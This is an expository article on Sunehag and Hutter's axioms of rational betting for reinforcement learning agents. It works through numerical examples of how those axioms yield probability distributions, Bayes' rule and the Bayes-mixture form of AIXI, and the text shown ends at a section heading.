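# Rationality axioms for reinforcement learning agents: from Bayes-mixture agents to optimistic ones

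## What problem do the axioms address?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from reward. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. If it knew how the environment responds to every action, it could calculate which actions to take. Usually it does not know, so a theory of such agents needs an account of how to choose under uncertainty.

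A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each way the world might work and maximises the reward it expects. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, took this idea to an extreme with AIXI, an idealised agent that assigns some probability to every environment a computer could simulate. Hutter and his colleague Peter Sunehag then asked whether they could derive the Bayesian approach from more basic rules about which bets an agent should accept or reject. An agent that obeys their strict rules acts as if it maximised expected reward under one probability distribution, as AIXI does. Their looser rules allow the agent a set of distributions, and it acts on whichever one gives it the highest expected reward.

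Sunehag and Hutter set out the strict rules in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (July 2011). Their companion paper, *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (November 2011), adds three further principles to the requirement of rationality and arrives at AIXI. *Optimistic AIXI*, which appeared at a conference in Oxford in December 2012, introduces the looser rules. Their *Optimistic agents are asymptotically optimal*, which appeared at a conference in Sydney the same month, proves that optimistic agents eventually act well in certain classes of environment. The long journal article *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (August 2015) combines and extends the conference papers.

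### Agents, environments and value

An agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation; the reward might be +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it and 0 at all other times. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

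A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history, so it already includes whatever learning the agent will do. For example, "press the right-hand button once, and if it gives no reward, never press it again" is a policy. Sunehag and Hutter can therefore treat a whole sequence of decisions as one decision, the choice of a policy at the outset. This lets them apply rules about single bets to an agent that acts repeatedly.

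An environment is also a rule. It sets the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the agent's action and the full history before it. In a deterministic environment, one pair of observation and reward has probability 1. Most of the mathematics of reinforcement learning concerns a simpler case, the Markov decision process, in which these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the general case, the agent may never face the same situation twice, and a single bad action can permanently ruin its prospects.

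To compare policies one needs a score. Sunehag and Hutter use geometric discounting: they pick a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply each reward by one more power of γ than the reward before it. The discounted sum is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the value of a policy in an environment is the expected size of this sum when the agent follows the policy there. Take γ = 0.9, and suppose a policy earns 0 on the first step, 1 on each of the next two and nothing afterwards. Its value is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. A policy that earns 1 on every step has value 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most that any policy can have if rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they do in the 2015 article. One can also ask for the value from some later history onwards; the count of powers then starts afresh at that point.

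The discount factor sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. At γ = 0.9, the rewards of roughly the next ten steps make up most of the sum. Sunehag and Hutter point out that at γ = 0.99999 the effective horizon is about 100,000 steps, far more than any practical planning method can search.

### When the agent does not know its environment

Suppose an agent faces two buttons. Each press of the left button gives a reward of 0.5. Each press of the right button gives 1 if the environment is "generous" and 0 if it is "barren", and the agent cannot tell in advance which it is in. Its designer assigns a prior probability of 0.7 to the generous environment and 0.3 to the barren one. The table below compares three policies with γ = 0.9, and its last column shows the results if the priors were instead 0.05 for generous and 0.95 for barren.

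| Policy | Value if generous | Value if barren | Value in the mixture, prior 0.7 on generous | Value in the mixture, prior 0.05 on generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always right | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Try right once, then keep to the better button | 10 | 4.5 | 8.35 | 4.775 |

The mixture environment is the weighted average of the environments in the class, with the prior probabilities as weights. For any policy, it gives each possible history 0.7 times the probability that the history has in the generous environment plus 0.3 times its probability in the barren one. A policy's value is a sum over histories of probability times discounted reward, so the weights carry straight through. For the policy in the last row, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 8.35. In general, if w(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν, ξ is the mixture and V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in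 ν, then

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν).

The averaging applies to whole histories, not to each step independently. In the mixture, the first press of the right button gives reward 1 with probability 0.7. If it does, the second press gives reward 1 with certainty, because the barren environment could not have produced that history. Such an agent learns only by conditioning the mixture on what has happened.

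A Bayes-mixture agent follows the policy with the highest value in its mixture environment:

π* = argmax over π of V(π, ξ).

With a prior of 0.7 on the generous environment, this is the policy that tries the right button once. The agent would learn nothing by pressing left first and would only delay the test.

Sunehag and Hutter use "AIXI" for every agent of this form, with any countable class of environments and any positive weights. AIXI in the narrow sense is the agent whose class contains all computable environments and whose prior favours simple ones. In Hutter's version with a finite lifetime and no discounting, each program that might be generating the agent's observations and rewards has weight 2^(−length in bits), and loses all its weight once its output contradicts the history. The technical definition uses a larger class, the "lower semi-computable" environments, which may involve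 chance and whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Sunehag and Hutter argue that the difference is smaller than it looks, since one can rewrite the prior over deterministic programs as a mixture over the larger class. No computer can run AIXI in the narrow sense. A program can approach AIXI's choices in the limit, but it has no general way of knowing when it has reached them.

### Optimal by definition

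In the last column of the table, the prior on the generous environment is only 0.05, and the best policy in the mixture is to press left forever. If the environment is in fact generous, the agent gets a value of 5 where 10 was available. It never finds out, because the left button gives the same reward in both environments. The agent is still optimal by its own measure, which is value in the mixture. If the designer had set the prior above 1/11, the agent would have tried the right button on its first move.

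Sunehag and Hutter complain that such a policy is "optimal by definition". It scores highest in the mixture, but its value in the true environment, or in another designer's mixture, may be much lower. A designer who picks a mixture and then recommends the policy because it does best in that mixture has given no reason for it beyond the choice of mixture.

Another, more basic question is why the agent should average over environments at all. Hutter says that Bayesians replace an unknown true distribution with a weighted mixture, but he does not defend this step. An agent could instead judge each policy in the table by its lower value, in which case it would always press left, whatever probabilities it assigned to the environments. If it judged by the higher value, it would begin with the right button. Neither rule needs a prior. If averaging is the rational choice, it should be possible to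 say what is wrong with an agent that does something else.

Sunehag and Hutter use axioms to place demands on the agent's outward behaviour, then try to deduce how it must work internally. In the companion paper's words, "we demand rationality instead of stating explicitly that the agent should have probabilistic beliefs", and they do the same for the updating of beliefs. By rationality they mean internal consistency, as economists and decision theorists had since the 1940s. Such an argument could support the Bayesian form of the agent, but it would leave open which environments belong in the class and how much weight each should get.

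### Representation theorems

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, its options can be given numbers such that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number. The simplest case, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), concerns a finite set of options. If the agent can compare any two of them, and if its preferences are transitive (whenever it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A), then each option can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the ranking by utility matches the ranking by preference. Conversely, if such utilities exist, the agent's preferences meet both conditions.

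Those numbers show only the order of the agent's preferences. To measure how much more the agent likes one thing than another, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used its preferences over lotteries with known probabilities in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences over lotteries obey a few axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. Their theorem takes the probabilities as given and derives the utilities from the agent's preferences.

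An agent in an unknown environment does not know the probabilities, so a theory that takes them as given does not suit it. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage assumed neither probabilities nor utilities. His agent chooses between acts, each of which has a consequence in each possible state of the world. From the agent's preferences among acts, Savage derived both a probability for the states and a utility for the consequences. This derivation requires more assumptions, and stronger ones.

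Sunehag and Hutter take a third starting point. Rewards in reinforcement learning are already numbers, so they take utility as given and derive only the probabilities. This keeps their axioms short, but it requires rewards that measure what matters from the start, on a scale where two units are worth exactly twice as much as one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could derive such a scale from the agent's preferences.

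Sunehag and Hutter's method descends from Frank Ramsey (1926) and Bruno de Finetti (1937), who read probabilities as fair betting odds. Ramsey also derived utilities, but Sunehag and Hutter need only the bets. Suppose an agent will pay 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. In their terms, it accepts a bet, which is a list of rewards with one entry for each outcome: +0.7 for rain and −0.3 for a dry day. Suppose it would just as readily sell the ticket at that price, and so accept −0.7 for rain and +0.3 for a dry day. Both bets have an expected reward of zero only if the probability of rain is 0.3. Sunehag and Hutter call such probabilities "implicit" because the agent may never have thought about probability, and they remark that the decision maker could be a human, a dog, a computer or just a set of rules.

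How much such a theorem can prove is disputed. People use representation theorems to characterise an agent's degrees of belief and utilities, and to justify the rule that one should have probabilistic beliefs and maximise expected utility. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, the philosophers Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can do neither. A defence of AIXI needs the second use. It has little need for the first, because Hutter built the probabilities into the agent, so nobody has to infer them from its choices.

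The axioms require an agent to have an opinion on every possible bet, which Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge is a large demand. In reinforcement learning, this means every way of attaching rewards to what might happen. An agent that must do this cannot avoid probabilities, but an agent with a single task often can. Similarly, someone choosing between two equally good and equally cheap pizza companies needs only a rough comparison of which is more often on time, without assigning numbers. A cleaning robot that gains reward for picking up dust and loses it for falling down the stairs has only one reward scheme to deal with, and the theorem applies to it only if it could also respond consistently to all the others.

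## What do the strict axioms say, and why do they yield one probability distribution?

Sunehag and Hutter start with one event that has m possible outcomes, such as tomorrow's weather or the winner of a race. A bet is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_m), where x_j is the reward for outcome j. An agent that accepts the bet receives the reward for the outcome that occurs, and an agent that rejects it receives nothing. Any list of m real numbers counts as a bet, so the set of bets is ℝᵐ. With two outcomes, each bet is a point in the plane.

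In the 2015 article, they describe an agent by two sets of bets. Z contains the bets that are acceptable to the agent, and Z̃ contains the bets that are rejectable. A bet may belong to both sets, in which case the agent may go either way. The agent is strictly rational if its two sets satisfy four axioms:

1. *Completeness*: Z ∪ Z̃ = ℝᵐ. Every bet is acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. *Symmetry*: x ∈ Z if and only if −x ∈ Z̃. A bet is acceptable exactly when its opposite, which turns each gain into an equal loss and each loss into an equal gain, is rejectable.
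3. *Convexity of accepting*: if x ∈ Z and y ∈ Z, and λ and γ are positive numbers, then λx + γy ∈ Z. The agent can rescale acceptable bets and add them together, and the result is still acceptable.
4. *Accepting sure profits*: if x_k > 0 for every outcome k, then x ∈ Z and x ∉ Z̃. The agent must accept a bet that is certain to make money.

Taking −x means taking the other side of x, as a bookmaker does with a customer. An agent that refuses to buy a ticket at some price must therefore be willing to sell it at that price.

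Sunehag and Hutter defend convexity by noting that λx is only a multiple of the same bet, and that two acceptable bets should be acceptable together. *Algebras of Sets and Coherent Sets of Gambles* (2021) derives the same condition from a linear scale of utility, which Sunehag and Hutter also assume for their rewards. On a linear scale, the bets an agent already holds cannot make another bet less attractive. The axiom would be much harder to defend for bets in money, since most people value an extra thousand dollars less when they already have more money.

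In 2011, Sunehag and Hutter worded the axioms slightly differently. They allowed the multipliers λ and γ to be zero, and they ruled out accepting a sure loss, which by symmetry is the same as ruling out rejecting a sure profit. They also required the agent to accept every bet that cannot lose, even if it might gain nothing. The agent must therefore take a free lottery ticket, whereas the 2015 axioms let it decline if it is certain that the ticket will not win.

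They also translate the axioms into preferences between bets. An agent finds x at least as good as y if x − y is acceptable to it, since x − y is what it gains by swapping y for x. Convexity makes these preferences transitive, because if x − y and y − z are both acceptable, so is their sum, x − z.

### Reading a probability off two outcomes

The earlier ticket pays 1 if it rains. We write each bet as a pair of rewards, first for rain and then for dry weather. Buying the ticket at price q is the bet (1 − q, −q), and selling it at that price is the opposite bet, (q − 1, q). De Finetti called the price q, taken as a fraction of the prize, the betting quotient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

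An agent that will buy at 0.25 will also buy at 0.2, because buying at 0.2 is the same as buying at 0.25 and receiving a sure 0.05. It will buy at a negative price, when someone pays it to take the ticket, and it will never buy at a price above 1. So there is a threshold price between 0 and 1, below which the agent buys and above which it does not. Whenever it refuses to buy, completeness makes the purchase rejectable, and symmetry then makes selling at that price acceptable. The agent therefore sells at every price above the threshold.

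The agent cannot sell below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the agent would sell at 0.2. It would also buy at 0.25, and the two deals together lose 0.05 whether or not it rains. Convexity would make this sure loss acceptable, which the axiom on sure profits forbids. The buying and selling prices therefore meet at 0.3, which is the agent's probability of rain.

The threshold also determines almost every other decision, because any bet that gains in one kind of weather and loses in the other is equivalent to buying or selling some number of these tickets at some price.

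| Bet (rain, dry) | Equivalent trade in rain tickets | 0.3 × rain + 0.7 × dry | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.2) | Buy 1 at 0.2 | 0.1 | Accept |
| (0.6, −0.4) | Buy 1 at 0.4 | −0.1 | Reject |
| (5, −2) | Buy 7 at 2/7 | 0.1 | Accept |
| (4, −2) | Buy 6 at 1/3 | −0.2 | Reject |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | Sell 1 at 0.5 | 0.2 | Accept |
| (0.7, −0.3) | Buy 1 at 0.3 | 0 | The axioms leave it open |

In the plane of bets, 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ = 0 is a straight line through the origin. The agent accepts every bet on one side of the line and rejects every bet on the other.

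With three or more outcomes, each outcome has its own ticket, and the thresholds must be consistent with each other. Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or wet. An agent buys a ticket on sun for 0.3 and a ticket on cloud for 0.3, and sells a ticket on "sun or cloud" for 0.5. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, but the agent has paid 0.6 and received 0.5, so it always loses 0.1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Someone can construct one against any agent whose betting quotients break the laws of probability, according to the Dutch Book theorem as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia.

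Ramsey and de Finetti used the threat of a sure loss as an argument for having probabilities, whereas Sunehag and Hutter rule out sure losses in the axioms themselves. If an agent accepted all three weather bets, convexity would require it to accept their sum. But the sum is a sure loss, which the axiom on sure profits, together with symmetry, makes unacceptable. So no strictly rational agent accepts all three.

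### The proof for any number of outcomes

For an event with finitely many outcomes, the representation theorem of Sunehag and Hutter states that a strictly rational agent has numbers p₁, …, p_m, none of them negative, such that

{x : Σ pᵢxᵢ > 0} ⊆ Z ⊆ {x : Σ pᵢxᵢ ≥ 0}.

Only one set of these numbers adds up to 1, and with that set, Σ pᵢxᵢ is the expected reward of the bet x. The agent accepts every bet with a positive expected reward and none with a negative one. The proof is geometric and extends to countably many outcomes, although the result then depends on which infinite lists count as bets.

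The zero bet, which pays nothing in any outcome, is its own opposite. It belongs to at least one of the two sets by completeness, and therefore to both by symmetry.

If two bets are acceptable, so is every bet on the straight line between them, which makes Z convex. Every positive multiple of an acceptable bet is also acceptable, so Z is made up of rays that start at zero. A set with both properties is called a convex cone. By symmetry, Z̃ is the mirror image of Z through zero, so it is a convex cone too. Neither cone is the whole space, because the agent cannot reject (1, …, 1), a sure profit, and so by symmetry it cannot accept (−1, …, −1).

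The two cones can overlap only along their edges. A bet is in the *interior* of a set if every bet close enough to it is also in the set. Suppose some bet x were in the interior of both Z and Z̃. Then x + d would be acceptable for every small enough change d, and −x would be acceptable by symmetry. Their sum is d, so every small enough bet would be acceptable. Scaling these bets up would make every bet acceptable, including (−1, …, −1), which is impossible.

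Neither interior is empty, since every sure profit lies in the interior of Z. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result in functional analysis, guarantees that a hyperplane separates two non-empty open convex sets that do not meet. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in general the set of points that satisfy one equation

p₁x₁ + … + p_mx_m = c,

where the coefficients are not all zero. Here c has to be 0, because both cones contain bets as close to zero as one likes, and a hyperplane that missed zero would leave some bets from both cones on the same side. One can choose the signs of the coefficients so that the sum Σ pᵢxᵢ is never negative in the interior of Z.

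Everything so far would also hold for two narrow cones with a wide gap between them, but completeness rules out such a gap. No acceptable bet has a negative sum, because adding a tiny sure profit to it would give a bet in the interior of Z on the wrong side of the hyperplane. Now take any bet x with a positive sum. Its opposite has a negative sum, so it is not acceptable. By symmetry x is not rejectable, so by completeness x must be acceptable.

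The coefficients can be turned into probabilities. None of them is negative, because if p₁, for example, were negative, the bet (M, 1, …, 1) would have a negative weighted sum for large enough M, even though it is a sure profit and therefore acceptable. The coefficients are not all zero, so dividing each by their total makes them add up to 1 without changing which bets have a positive weighted sum.

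Finally, two different distributions cannot both represent the agent, because they would assign some outcome different probabilities, such as 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if that outcome occurs sells for 0.35. Buying it has a positive expected reward under the first distribution and a negative one under the second, so the agent would have to both accept and not accept the purchase.

Conversely, any probability distribution gives an agent that satisfies all four axioms. This agent accepts every bet whose expected reward is zero or more and rejects every bet whose expected reward is zero or less. The axioms therefore do not restrict which distribution the agent has. For example, an agent that is almost certain of rain in the Sahara tomorrow is as rational by these axioms as one that consults the forecast.

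### What each axiom contributes

In their companion paper of November 2011, Sunehag and Hutter state that every axiom is needed for the conclusion. Examples of simple agents in the two-outcome case confirm this for the 2015 version.

Without the axiom on sure profits, an agent could regard every bet as both acceptable and rejectable. It would satisfy the other three axioms but have no probabilities. Another agent could accept a bet exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. A hyperplane would separate the bets it accepts from those it rejects, but both coefficients would be negative, so the agent would accept sure losses.

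Without convexity, the other axioms don't guarantee a single probability distribution. Suppose an agent treats the probability of rain as 0.5 when no more than 1 unit is at stake either way, and as 0.2 for anything larger. It buys one rain ticket at 0.4, which is the bet (0.6, −0.4), but refuses a bundle of ten, which is the bet (6, −4). This agent has an opinion on every bet, treats opposite sides symmetrically and accepts every sure profit, yet no single distribution fits its decisions.

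Without the symmetry axiom, the agent may refuse both sides of a bet. For example, suppose an agent accepts a bet exactly when its expected reward is at least zero both when the probability of rain is 0.2 and when it is 0.4. The agent will buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains for up to 0.2, and sell one for 0.4 or more. At 0.3 it will do neither. The acceptable bets form a convex cone narrower than a half-plane.

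The same cone also shows what happens without completeness. If the agent accepts the same bets as before but rejects only their opposites, symmetry now holds, along with convexity and the acceptance of sure profits. But when someone offers the agent a ticket at 0.3, it neither accepts nor rejects the purchase.

Completeness is a substantive assumption, although Sunehag and Hutter write that it "is really describing the setting rather than an assumption". The statisticians Peter Williams (1975) and Peter Walley (1991) had built a theory on very similar axioms without it, and Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017) set out that theory's geometry in *A polarity theory for sets of desirable gambles*. Their agent can add and rescale the bets, or "gambles", that it accepts. It accepts any gamble that may gain and cannot lose, and it avoids sure losses. A closure condition makes the set of accepted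 gambles include its boundary.

Each agent of this kind corresponds to exactly one closed convex set of probability distributions, a result the paper credits to Walley. The agent accepts a gamble when its expected reward is at least zero under every distribution in the set. An agent corresponds to a single distribution only if its set of accepted gambles is *maximal*, meaning that it can't be enlarged without breaking the axioms. In the rain example, the set of distributions contains every one that gives rain a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. To make its set of accepted gambles maximal, the agent has to choose a price in that range and trade on both sides of it, as completeness requires. Whether a rational agent must always choose is a separate dispute, but without completeness or an equally strong requirement, the theorem gives a set of distributions.

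### Bets with an expected reward of zero

The theorem does not settle what the agent does when a bet's expected reward is exactly zero. The proof separates only the interiors of the two cones, and these bets lie on the boundary.

When two outcomes each have probability 1/2, the bets with zero expected reward are the multiples of (1, −1). One strictly rational agent treats all of them as both acceptable and rejectable. Another accepts the positive multiples and only rejects the negative ones, while a third does the reverse. All three agents satisfy the four axioms and have the same probabilities.

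Sunehag and Hutter claim in the 2015 article that a strictly rational agent must treat the zero bet, and no other, as both acceptable and rejectable. They are right about the zero bet, but other bets can also be both. For example, if an agent accepts a bet exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and rejects it exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then the bet (1, −1) is both acceptable and rejectable. The axioms imply only that any such bet has an expected reward of zero.

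The theorem holds despite the error, since the proof uses only the fact that the zero bet is in both sets, but the error would affect the interpretation. An agent is indifferent between two options x and y when x − y is both acceptable and rejectable. If the remark were true, a strictly rational agent could be indifferent only between options with identical rewards in every outcome. It could not be indifferent between winning 1 on heads and winning 1 on tails with a fair coin. De Finetti's method of inferring an agent's probability, by finding a price at which it is indifferent between buying and selling a ticket, would also fail.

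The remark does hold for agents that break every tie. Suppose an agent gives each of three outcomes probability 1/3. When a bet's expected reward is zero, the agent accepts the bet if the reward in outcome 1 is positive and rejects it if that reward is negative. If that reward is also zero, it applies the same test to outcome 2. It accepts (1, −1, 0) because of outcome 1, and (0, 1, −1) because of outcome 2. Only the zero bet leaves it undecided. Such an agent has a ranked list of distributions and consults each one only when all those before it have produced a tie. Benavoli and colleagues call this list a lexicographic probability, since a dictionary orders words in the same way. They prove that such lists represent all the agents that break every tie and accept every bet that may gain and cannot lose.

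Their closure condition has the opposite effect. If the set of accepted bets includes its boundary, every bet with an expected reward of zero is acceptable and, by symmetry, also rejectable. The strict axioms require neither continuity nor closure, so they allow both kinds of agent.

The 2011 and 2015 wordings also differ only at the boundary. An agent that is certain of dry weather assigns an expected reward of zero to the free rain ticket, (1, 0). The 2011 axioms require it to accept this ticket, while the 2015 axioms let it refuse. Both versions allow it to accept the opposite bet, (−1, 0), which can lose but never win.

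### From bets on two races to Bayes' rule

In the 2011 paper, Sunehag and Hutter recover more of probability theory by looking at what happens when someone offers the agent only some of the possible bets. Their example is a pair of horse races. Each outcome is now a pair of results, and the theorem gives the agent a probability for every pair. Suppose that each race has a favourite and that the agent's decisions yield these probabilities:

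| | Second favourite wins | Second favourite loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First favourite wins | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| First favourite loses | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Now suppose that a bookmaker takes bets on the first race only. A bet that pays a if the first favourite wins and b if it loses is still a bet on the pair of races, one whose reward ignores the second result. The agent therefore already has an opinion on it. Its expected reward is 0.4a + 0.1a + 0.2b + 0.3b = 0.5a + 0.5b, so on these bets the agent acts as if the first favourite had probability 0.5. In general, if i is the result of the first race and j the result of the second,

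Pr(i) = Σⱼ Pr(i, j).

This is the *marginal* probability of i, and it comes from restricting Z to the bets that depend on i alone.

For conditional probabilities, Sunehag and Hutter restrict Z in a different way. They keep only the bets that pay zero unless a certain result occurs in one of the races. Suppose the agent buys a ticket at price q that pays 1 if the second favourite wins, on the understanding that the whole deal is off if the first favourite loses. The agent gains 1 − q if both favourites win, loses q if only the first one wins, and otherwise gains and loses nothing. The expected reward is

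0.4(1 − q) − 0.1q = 0.4 − 0.5q,

which is positive when q is below 0.8. On bets that stand only if the first favourite wins, the agent acts as if the second favourite had probability 0.8. This is 0.4 divided by 0.5, and the general rule is

Pr(j | i) = Pr(i, j) / Pr(i).

The division makes the restricted probabilities add up to 1. It changes no decisions, because dividing an expected reward by a positive number does not change its sign.

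One can just as well condition the first race on the second. The probability that the first favourite wins, given that the second does, is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Multiplying either conditional probability by the marginal probability of its condition gives back the same entry in the table: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. In general,

Pr(i) Pr(j | i) = Pr(j) Pr(i | j),

which is one form of Bayes' rule. For a longer sequence of events, Sunehag and Hutter define learning by combining the two restrictions. The agent conditions on the events it has seen and sums over those that lie beyond the next one.

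The construction fails when the condition has probability zero. Benavoli and colleagues give an example with two outcomes and an agent that accepts every bet with x₁ ≥ 0, so it is certain of outcome 1. If this agent is restricted to bets that stand only if outcome 2 occurs, every bet has x₁ = 0, so it accepts them all, including a certain loss if outcome 2 occurs. The restricted agent therefore breaks the axiom on sure profits, even though the original agent satisfies the strict axioms. Sunehag and Hutter's definition does not exclude this case. Lexicographic probabilities avoid the problem because the agent can use a later distribution in its list that gives outcome 2 a positive probability.

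A larger limitation is that the agent judges all of these bets before the first race. The restricted set contains the bets it would accept now on condition that the first favourite wins, but it might not accept the same bets once the favourite has won. Suppose it then values a ticket on the second favourite at 0.6. The agent satisfies the strict axioms both before the race, with the probabilities in the table, and afterwards, with different probabilities.

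Philosophers give separate arguments for these two requirements. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) presents one from Ramsey and de Finetti for having probabilities at all, and another from David Lewis for planning to update them by conditioning. Lewis's argument relies on bets at different times. Before the first race, the agent buys the conditional ticket on the second favourite for 0.8 and takes an even side bet that gains 0.1 if the first favourite wins and loses 0.1 if it does not. Both deals have an expected reward of zero. If the first favourite loses, the ticket is refunded and the agent loses 0.1 on the side bet. If the first favourite wins, the agent gains 0.1 on the side bet but then sells the ticket for 0.6, losing 0.2 on it, so it again loses 0.1 overall.

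Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a similar case in which three wagers together guarantee the agent a two-cent loss. He calls it a *diachronic* Dutch book because the agent cannot make the last wager at the same time as the other two. The convexity axiom does not rule it out, because that axiom adds up bets that the agent finds acceptable at one time. Theorems that use diachronic Dutch books to support conditioning also need assumptions about which evidence the agent might receive, as J. Dmitri Gallow notes in the abstract of *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019, PhilArchive).

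In their companion paper, Sunehag and Hutter add a separate principle for updating, time consistency, rather than relying on the strict axioms. They state it for an agent that predicts a sequence of bits. If the next bit agrees with the agent's prediction, and the rewards for the remaining bits are unchanged, the agent must keep the rest of its prediction. They argue that any two sequences the evidence has not contradicted must then keep their relative probabilities, and that without this principle the agent could "change its mind regarding what beliefs it started with". In the racing example, the agent began by giving two wins four times the probability of a win followed by a loss. To keep that ratio after a win in the first race, it must give the second favourite a 0.8 probability of winning.

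## How do rules about bets determine the form of AIXI?

The strict axioms give probabilities to an agent that bets on events it cannot influence, such as a race or tomorrow's weather. A reinforcement learning agent influences what happens next, so Sunehag and Hutter widened the definition of a bet to cover such agents. In 2011 they began with a choice between two actions, then considered a choice between whole policies, and ended with bets on which environment is the true one.

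### Choosing between two actions

Suppose a robot can go upstairs by lift or on foot. The lift gives a reward of 2 if it works and −1 if it gets stuck. The stairs give 1 if the robot climbs them safely and −3 if it falls. The two routes have different outcomes, so the robot cannot subtract one list of rewards from the other entry by entry. Sunehag and Hutter treat the two results as a pair. If x is the list of rewards for action 1 and y is the list for action 2, choosing action 1 means accepting a bet that pays xᵢ − yⱼ when action 1 would lead to outcome i and action 2 to outcome j. For the robot, choosing the lift is this bet:

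| | Stairs safe | Fall on the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lift works | 1 | 5 |
| Lift gets stuck | −2 | 2 |

Nobody could ever settle such a bet, because the robot takes only one route and never learns what would have happened on the other. Fortunately, it needs no opinion on how the two results are related. If the lift works with probability 0.6 and the climb is safe with probability 0.9, the expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.6. The bet in the table then has an expected reward of 0.2, however the failures are correlated. In general, there are non-negative numbers pᵢ for action 1 and qⱼ for action 2 such that the agent prefers action 1 whenever

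Σ pᵢxᵢ > Σ qⱼyⱼ.

These numbers are probabilities only if each set adds up to 1. The 2011 paper's proof finds the p's from choices in which action 2 pays nothing, and the q's from choices in which action 1 pays nothing. Each set of choices determines its numbers only up to a positive multiple, and the proof does not show that the two multiples match. Suppose the robot weighs the lift's outcomes by 0.6 and 0.4, and the stairs' outcomes by 1.8 and 0.2. It has an opinion on every pair of bets, its opinions are symmetric and convex, and it accepts any sure profit from one route when the other pays nothing. But if the lift pays 1 for certain and the stairs pay 0.6 for certain, it takes the stairs, because its weights for the stairs add up to 2, and 2 × 0.6 is more than 1.

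The sure-profit axiom excludes this robot only if it applies to pairs of outcomes. The agent must then choose action 1 whenever every possible reward from action 1 is higher than every possible reward from action 2. Let P be the sum of the p's and Q the sum of the q's. Suppose action 1 always gives reward c + ε and action 2 always gives reward c. The agent must choose action 1, so P(c + ε) ≥ Qc for every c and every positive ε, however small. Setting c = 1 gives P ≥ Q, and setting c = −1 gives Q ≥ P. The sums are therefore equal, and dividing every p and q by this total gives each action a probability distribution without changing any choice.

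With more than two actions, the bets have to concern the results of all the actions together. Otherwise, the robot could assign the lift a different probability of working depending on whether the alternative is the stairs or a ramp.

### Choosing a policy for a lifetime

An agent can choose between whole policies in the same way. In their 2015 article, Sunehag and Hutter consider an agent that will act for T steps. Only finitely many histories are possible, and each contains its own rewards, so each has a fixed discounted return. The choice of policy affects only the probabilities of the histories. (The article states that the list of returns "does depend" on the policy. This seems to be a slip, because the reason it gives, that rewards are part of the history, implies the opposite.)

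This example uses the two buttons from earlier, with the same γ = 0.9 and prior of 0.7 on the generous environment, but the agent presses only twice.

| History | Return | Probability if always left | Probability if always right | Probability if it tries right once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays 0.5, left pays 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right pays 1, right pays 1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Right pays 0, right pays 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
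| Right pays 0, left pays 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Expected return | | 0.95 | 1.33 | 1.465 |

A strictly rational agent chooses the policy with the highest expected return, which here is to try the right button once. Sunehag and Hutter write ξ for the agent's beliefs about histories and conclude that the agent maximises V(π, ξ).

An agent that chooses its policy at the start also needs a reason to stick to it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a Bayes-mixture agent's plan for a later history is still optimal when the agent reaches that history, if its discounting is consistent over time. Geometric discounting is consistent because each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. Suppose instead that an agent halves the value of every future reward, however distant. Before day 10, it prefers a reward of 15 on day 11 to a reward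 of 10 on day 10, but on day 10 it takes the 10.

The theorem does not guarantee that ξ is an environment, because it treats each policy as a separate option with its own distribution over histories. In the table, the first press of the right button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 under both policies that start with it. An agent could instead assign this reward probability 0.7 under one policy and 0.4 under the other and still obey the strict axioms. But no environment could produce both probabilities, because its response to the first press cannot depend on what the agent plans to do next.

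### Betting on which environment is true

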